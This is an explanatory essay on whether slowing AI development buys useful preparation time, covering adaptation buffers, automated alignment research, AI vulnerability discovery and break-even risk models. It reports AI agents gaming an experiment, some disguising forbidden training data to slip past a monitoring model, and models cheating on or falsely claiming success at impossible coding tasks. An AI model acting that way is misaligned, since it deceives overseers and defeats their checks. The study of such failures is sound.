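The three US agencies expect criminals and hostile states to gain the same AI capabilities eventually. They aim to strengthen digital systems before that happens, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.) They hope to use an adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Helen Toner of CSET used the term in 2025 when she argued that societies should build defences during this time because they could not contain a capability for ever.

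To use the buffer, a developer must first notice the capability and tell defenders about it. Defenders then need access to the model or its findings, and time to repair what the model could attack. Anthropic's early disclosure to cryptographers followed this sequence. The buffer ends when somebody publishes an equally capable model, works out the method independently or steals it. CBS News points out that any code-breaking algorithm an AI company discovers could be stolen, which is another reason to secure the companies first.

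In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trailed the best models by about three months on average. Three months is long enough to install many software fixes but far too short to replace government hardware. The average may not hold for a particular danger, because a downloadable model can match the best ones on common tests and still lack a specialised skill.

Faster AI research can shrink or lengthen the buffer, depending on who speeds up. Suppose that at the old pace the leading company would reach a capability in 12 months and its followers in 18, a buffer of six months. If everyone doubles their pace, the leader gets there in six months and the followers in nine, so the buffer shrinks to three months. If only the leader doubles its pace, it gets there in six months but the followers still take 18, so the buffer grows to 12 months.

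Acceleration within a single company can give defenders more time against outsiders, but it also brings the capability forward by six months and prolongs internal use, which has its own dangers.

### Too early and too late

All of these preparations face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

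The first draft of the AI Act came too early in this sense, since its drafters did not foresee how important general-purpose models would become. Cryptography has the opposite problem. People understand its weaknesses better than they did in the 1970s, but the old methods are now built into a great many devices. There is a period between these two extremes when people know enough to act and can still do so easily. Faster progress would shorten that period unless people also learned faster.

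Collingridge's answer was to favour technologies and decisions that people can easily correct later. Examples include crypto-agility, which means designing systems so that their encryption methods can be easily replaced, and laws that let regulators update technical thresholds. This approach reduces the harm from mistakes, but only when there is time to correct them. It helps little if a model has been stolen or people can no longer shut down an AI system.

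### What a pause bought in 1974

Biologists once stopped some of their own work to write rules for it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about joining DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting.

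In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for the researchers it paid. These rules came just under two years after the letter. The authorities later relaxed many of them as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

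The moratorium is good evidence that a short pause can produce usable rules, but AI differs in ways that make a similar result harder to achieve. In 1974, few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and funders could withhold grants from those that broke the guidelines. The biotechnology industry had barely begun, whereas AI companies already have private investors and expect enormous profits. Berg's group could also name the experiments it wanted scientists to defer, but the work that makes an AI system dangerous may look much like the work that makes it useful. Sealed laboratories and weakened microbes were plausible safeguards, and nobody has an equally convincing safeguard for an AI more capable than its overseers.

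### Would people use the extra time?

A common objection is that people waste extra time unless a deadline forces them to act. The encryption case partly supports this. Experts had known about the quantum threat for decades, yet in June 2026 the White House was still giving agencies 30 days to name the person who would lead their migration. If governments treat a slowdown in AI as a reason to postpone their own work, they could face the same danger later, no better prepared.

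A deadline doesn't guarantee readiness. The EU set a date for its rules on high-risk AI, failed to finish the standards in time and moved the date. Companies that had prepared early gained little. A deadline works better when the people who must meet it have enough staff and technical knowledge, and when it is hard to postpone. The year 2000 was such a deadline for organisations that had to repair old software, because no legislature could postpone it.

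The objection is therefore strongest against an open-ended delay with no assigned work. The 1974 moratorium avoided this problem by naming the experiments to defer and calling a meeting to decide what to do next. Some preparation also continues without a political deadline. Vaccine researchers and security engineers have their own reasons to finish, so extra years are useful to them even if parliaments waste the time.

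## Could AI systems speed up the preparation too?

Perhaps the best reply to concerns about the shortage of time is that AI can also speed up preparation, including safety research, cyber defence, medicine and policy analysis. Even some supporters of pacing accept much of this. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be "among our best tools for defending" against careless or malicious AI.

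If the reply is right, what matters is the ratio of the two speeds. Leaving out the lag before society feels the effects, the inequality from the first section becomes

b/a ≥ P/T.

As in that section, *a* and *b* are how many times as fast AI progress and preparation become, and *T* and *P* are the years available and the years needed at the old pace. With the same invented values, *T* = 10 and *P* = 8, if AI progress doubled in speed, preparation would have to become 1.6 times as fast.

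METR estimated *a* at about 2 for one company. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of *b*, which would have to cover everything from clinical trials to elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, to speed up most, and drug development to gain less because it needs slow experiments.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

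The best evidence concerns alignment, the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the question of whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help developers build the next models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

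| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
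| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would fix it in a small open model. For each attempt, an agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model, and the agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.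 The agents could see each other's results and build on them. A method scored well only if it improved every benchmark, and the researchers rejected any that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

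For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of about six hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. Anthropic's summary also makes the agents' lead look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six people's methods. Elsewhere it describes the agents' best method as 20 percent better than the best human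 one, which is a more relevant comparison because a laboratory would use its best idea. By that comparison, the best human method closed more than 60 percent of the gap on deception.

The study still shows that AI can do a useful kind of safety research cheaply and with little guidance. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But the agents needed watching, because a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few it disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. The monitor was itself a Claude model, so the true number could be higher.

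### Faster bug-hunting, slower repairs

Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Amodei. He called that scale representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The article cites no outside check, and readers can't tell from the total how many of the issues were serious.

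Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's other findings. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Anthropic later used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. CyberScoop reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 were high-severity or critical. Six independent security firms and Anthropic reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that more than 90 percent were real, although only about 62 percent deserved the high rating.

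Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. According to TechRadar, several organisations with early access to Mythos told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but that verifying and patching them had become the bottleneck. Hackread's *Claude Mythos AI Identified 10,000+ Software Vulnerabilities in One Month* gives an average patching time of two weeks. If a team can fix ten bugs a week and AI starts finding 100, its list of unfixed bugs grows by 90 every week, and that list would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

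The same skills help attackers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in two. Anthropic ran the test with some of the browser's defences removed, and nobody outside the company has replicated it.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and once they have fixed a flaw everywhere, no one can exploit it. But finding new flaws faster would not have stopped this autumn's attacks in Switzerland and Britain, which mostly used old ones.

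### A three-year programme in 1.2 years

The same problem arises whenever AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose preparing for a new capability takes two years of research and engineering, followed by a year of consultation and legislation. If AI makes the research and engineering ten times faster, they take 0.2 years, but the consultation and legislation still take a year. The whole programme then takes 1.2 years instead of three, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

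In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*,

b = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster software runs with extra processors. For a three-year programme, it gives the following times.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Time if that share goes ten times faster | Time if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
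| Half | 1.65 years | 1.5 years |
| Two thirds | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| Nine tenths | 0.57 years | 0.3 years |

Speeding up preparation by a factor of 2.5 would be enough to keep up with AI progress that had doubled in speed. But if a third of the work can't be sped up, preparation can never become more than three times as fast, however good the AI is. Chan and colleagues think full automation could make AI progress ten times faster in about a year and a half, in which case *b*/*a* would be at most 0.3. The reply is therefore much stronger for the next year or two than for an intelligence explosion.

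The programme would also take one year instead of 1.2 if a legislature could consult the public while the research was still going on. That isn't always possible, because a law that requires a safety test is of little use until somebody has invented the test. But governments have good reason to start the slow parts first, because waiting a year to begin consulting loses the whole year, even if better AI could later make up nearly all of a year's delay in the research.

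### Who checks the safety research?

AI can save time on safety research only if someone can tell whether the results are right. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment of a model's safety, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

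AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. People who work on capabilities can usually measure what they want directly. Anyone with the right training can check a proof or see whether a program runs, but it is much harder to judge whether test results show that a powerful new model is safe to use. Researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous model just to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in artificial situations, and then have to decide how much those results mean.

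Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. They share the worry about speed because harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can't try hundreds of fixes if each test takes that long. The evidence so far covers the part of alignment that is easiest to automate, and nobody knows how large that part is.

Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes may also be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be errors no human would make. An agent might, for instance, put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to the model. Developers' own tests already show models hiding failure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5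 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

A large volume of research could make the problem worse. Suppose an AI writes ten papers that all conclude a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but one in five if they all rely on the same assumption and it has a one-in-five chance of being false. Copies of one model share their training and may well share their assumptions, so ten papers from them could provide little more evidence than one.

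Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, and Bowkis and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment. They discuss two remedies: breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check, and training AI on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over. Neither yet works reliably for this purpose. Until one does, people have to do much of the checking, and the number of people who can do it grows slowly.

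### Methods that have to work on the next model

Safety methods also have to work on models more capable than the ones researchers developed them on. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

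The result is encouraging, but the stronger model was only two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is roughly a month of progress at the pace METR measured at Anthropic. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the study did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Larger jumps in capability would be harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models are fairly easy to catch misbehaving because they often write down what they intend to do. A more capable model might not, and a testing method that seemed reliable on earlier models could fail unnoticed. If developers then used that model to help assess the next one, the mistake could carry over into the new assessment.

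### Votes and budgets

An AI could draft a bill overnight and summarise 10,000 public comments in a morning, but the people who will live under the law need time to hear about it, argue over it and organise against it if they object. People on the losing side of a political decision accept it partly because they had a fair chance to influence it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower.

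Plenty of official delay has no such value. For example, late technical standards held up Europe's AI rules. Nobody's consent depended on those standards, and AI might have helped to finish them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly difficult for officials to use advanced AI. In the three-year example, such reforms might cut the fixed year to eight or nine months, but a democracy could not cut it to a week.

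Safety research also competes for compute. The experiments on the ten failures needed little, but tests that run for days would use chips a company could otherwise use to make its models more capable. Mathur reports that Anthropic recently moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. This is a real commitment, but headcount doesn't show how a company divides its chips, and METR was not able to check how Anthropic divides its own. A company under pressure from rivals could have excellent automated safety researchers and barely use them. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

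### Speeding up defence, slowing down danger

Preparation can catch up if *b* rises or if *a* falls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. On this view, slowing a technology can be worthwhile even if somebody will eventually build it, because it matters whether, for example, a vaccine arrives before or after an engineered virus.

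Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a related idea called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name is short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants inventors to focus on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, preferably without giving any central authority more power. He is enthusiastic about most technology but thinks AI calls for unusual caution.

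Both ideas are easier to apply when defence and attack need different technologies. An air filter protects people and is useless as a weapon, but Mythos can repair a browser or break into it. With such a model, the remaining option is to control who gets it first. Anthropic did this when it gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview and kept it from the public, which let defenders use part of the adaptation buffer.

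Safety research is just as hard to separate from capability research. A model that hallucinates less is both safer and a better product. An agent that resists prompt injection can be trusted with more jobs, including AI research. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model less capable, but their rules would have allowed a method that made it more capable. Someone could also use their system of agents, shared results and automatic scores to look for better coding models by replacing the safety benchmarks with coding ones.

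Safety researchers need capable models too. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. If he is right, slowing capabilities then would also have slowed safety research. But today's models are useful both as subjects of safety research and for carrying it out. A company could stop training stronger models for a year and keep using its current ones for safety research, so *b* could stay high while *a* fell.

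Someone would have to decide which work counts as safety. Anthropic exempts safety work from a waiting period it has adopted for new models, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. An outside examiner could judge projects by their results as well as their stated purpose, for example by testing whether a supposed safety method also made the model better at AI research. Such a review would still miss some effects, because a safety discovery can help capability researchers months later.

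Some defensive work, such as repairing a flaw in Firefox, protecting a model's weights from theft or designing a better air filter, does almost nothing to make the next model more capable. Governments can pay for AI help with such work now, without first settling how to separate safety research from capability research.

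## What is lost by going slower?

About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine might prevent or cure. If AGI would bring that medicine and reduce poverty, delaying it by a year would mean that some people die who could have lived and others stay poor for a year longer. This is the best argument for speed because even someone who fully accepts that AI is dangerous can make it.

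In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guessed that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks many more brilliant researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the results Amodei imagines include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

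Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells take days to grow and human trials can take years. He also admits that his predictions aren't based on a rigorous method. He runs a company that sells AI, and nobody can check the forecast until such an AI exists.

### What AI has delivered so far

The results so far are real but much smaller. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. With only 71 patients, the trial was too small to show whether the drug prolongs life.

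A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is stronger evidence, since it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain grids of numbers in 48 steps. The previous best method, which dated from 1969, took 49.

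The two medical results came from specialised software, which a slowdown in frontier models need not affect. Doctors and scientists could also keep using the general models they already have. So society would lose only the additional benefit of more capable models, and today's results provide little evidence of how large that would be.

Going slower would also delay economic growth. Suppose AI raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. If the faster growth began immediately, a person who earns $2,000 today would earn about $5,190 in ten years. If it began a year later, she would earn about $4,810. For as long as the fast growth lasted, she would be about 7 percent poorer than she would have been without the delay.

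### The break-even sum

How much safer would a year's delay have to make the world to be worth its cost in lives? Let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number who die each year, and *s* the share of those deaths that AGI would prevent. Delay costs *sD* lives. If it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by *x*, it saves *xN* lives on average, so it is worthwhile if

*x* > *sD*/*N*.

With 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, *D*/*N* is 0.75 percent. If AGI would prevent every death, a year's delay must lower the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If AGI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Other assumptions also change the answer.

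| Assumptions | Break-even cut in risk for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AGI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AGI prevents all deaths, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone first | 0.6 points |
| AGI prevents all deaths, but those it saves gain 15 years each, while a catastrophe costs people 40 | 0.28 points |
| AGI prevents all deaths, and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of people | 7.5 points |

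The fourth row counts years of life instead of lives. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, so without a cure for ageing they lose fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe would. If AGI cured ageing, each death in either group would mean centuries of lost life, and the answer would return to 0.75 points.

Delaying AGI would cause a loss even if its benefits spread slowly. If new cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay in AGI would push the whole process back by a year, though the harm would come later. The loss would be smaller if something else, such as the time needed for trials, would have held up the cures anyway.

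Whether a cut of 0.75 points is plausible depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is 10 percent, a year of delay has to remove about a thirteenth of it. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay has to remove three quarters of it, and if it is below 0.75 percent, no delay can save enough lives. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone therefore has a good reason to oppose delay, at least if they count only people now alive. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent or more should mainly want to know whether safety researchers would use the time well.

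### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this kind of calculation much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as

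(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even value is about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, it falls to 33 percent.

These figures do not mean that people should accept a 97 percent risk today, because waiting might lower it. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best time to wait is

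*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. The table gives some of the waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5 percent risk today | 20 percent risk today | 80 percent risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 13.8 years |
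| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if safety work moves very fast. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is steady but slow.

The shorter waits depend heavily on the death rate. An average of 40 more years of life implies a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. At 0.75 percent, the best wait for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about 11 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so 11 years is too long, but even a rate of 1 percent gives more than eight years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, launching immediately is still best at either rate.

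The best time to launch also depends on how much people value the distant future. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and safety work achieves nothing. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch immediately, but if people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, it is best never to launch.

In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research can speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one example, where AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months, after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. He summarises the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

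This advice assumes that someone will be able and willing to stop at the right moment, and that a finished AGI is fairly safe while researchers study it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt the second assumption, because it happened during a test, before any release.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and says that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to less careful developers or becoming permanent. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as support for acceleration despite its caveats.

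### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. The simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly risk of extinction *δ*. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is about 6 in the United States today, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the right side is 10, which is more than 6, so it is worth using AI for a while.

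How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses value as they get richer. If its value is inversely proportional to income, so that doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If its value is inversely proportional to the square of income, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use AI at all in either case.

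In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different values of γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The first case above corresponds to γ = 1 and the second to γ = 2.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite income immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
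| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI would extend people's lives than if it would only make them richer. But AI's medical benefits are much less certain than assumed in the table.

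Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. He says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further and only then make this calculation. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was best in some cases.

### Getting through a dangerous period

Faster growth might also lower the total risk. If people already have dangerous technologies, halting progress leaves them exposed year after year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up all technology equally would usually make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. Society would spend less time at each dangerous stage. It would also become rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. As a result, risk would rise at first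 and later fall.

Suppose the world must pass through a 20-year period with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the period lasts ten years and the total risk falls to about 4.9 percent. If the yearly risk also doubles, the total stays about the same, and if it more than doubles, speeding up increases the total risk.

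In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high" (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025). But their argument assumes that all technology speeds up equally, which would not hold if automated research sped up AI capabilities more than safety work.

The argument also depends on society spending its wealth on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a failure to coordinate could prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman raised a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier version, in a comment relayed on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He said it treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world. In reality, a company or country that takes a risk may keep much of the profit while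 everyone shares the danger.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of living with a model of a given capability, which grows with time, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down adds to the first and does not by itself reduce the second. Delay therefore lowers the total risk only if safety research in the extra time makes each later model sufficiently less dangerous.

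Gan estimates how much an AI company's customers might lose if it went slower. He models an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at nearly all intellectual work. He uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. In one plan, the company first uses all its compute for safety research and then develops the same models up to a year late. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent in his model. Customers lose all the value of the company's services in the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years.

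If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his central case, seven and a half months of it would meet his limit on monthly risk and reduce five-year value by 4.1 percent. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet the limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Nobody has measured this productivity, and the 75 percent figure is a judgement by a group that favours slowing down. The calculation also leaves out the harm from cures arriving late.

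### People who have not been born

If future generations count, safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If people could one day settle other star systems, enormous numbers of happy lives could exist, and every year of delay would lose some of them. Extinction would lose them all, while even a delay that long would lose only a small share, because the opportunity lasts for billions of years.

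Suppose people could flourish for a billion years. One percent of that is ten million years, so cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would make up for a ten-million-year delay. This assumes that preventing a happy person from ever existing is a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that assumption, and for them the interests of people alive now still matter most.

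This argument favours delay only if delay lowers the risk of extinction. If humanity faces other dangers while it waits, it should stop waiting once another year adds more risk from those dangers than it removes from AI. Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles. This is a problem if a few company leaders decide for everyone.

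### Who pays for speed and who pays for delay

Delay does the most harm to people who are old or ill. Suppose AGI would certainly save anyone still alive when it arrives. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying in the coming year should, for her own sake, accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in that year, so he should accept the same delay if it cuts the risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

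Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally want AGI sooner than comfortable people should. A society that gives extra weight to the worst off would then have another reason to hurry. But many grandparents care about their grandchildren, who have more to lose from a catastrophe, and many young people want their parents cured.

Jones's model also implies that poor people should accept more risk, because extra income does more for them. They would benefit only if the gains reached them, and Amodei is less confident about that than about the cures themselves because of corruption and weak institutions. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and many existing treatments have still not reached everyone who needs them. A poor country could therefore face the full risk of a catastrophe but receive the benefits years after rich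 countries do.

Rapid AI development does harm well before any catastrophe, for instance to young people looking for their first job and to organisations that criminals attack with AI. Delay would also cost AI companies and their investors money, which is a reason to treat their estimates of the benefits with care.

### What people say they want

In surveys, the American public supports caution much more than AI researchers do. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup asked about rules as much as speed, and did not mention that slower development might delay cures.

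The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits, but Gallup's result is consistent with these findings.

AI researchers were almost evenly divided on whether slower or faster progress would be better. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and asked some what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Those asked were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about rivals getting ahead. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed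 and 38 percent faster progress. Only 5 percent chose much slower progress.

The same researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk is 5 percent, a year's delay would have to remove about 15 percent of it to pass the strictest version of the break-even test for extinction. Researchers who agree about the danger could therefore still disagree about speed, because they expect another year of safety work to reduce the risk by different amounts. The researchers surveyed also answered before the acceleration at Anthropic, so "the current speed" meant a slower pace than it would now.

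## Would rivals use the time?

In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues assumed that a change of speed would affect every project equally, but a real slowdown might affect only the developers who agree to it. If one company stops using AI in its research while its rivals carry on, it loses its lead, and the most capable models come from companies that were less willing to stop. The same could happen between countries. Many people who accept that AI is dangerous oppose slowing down for this reason.

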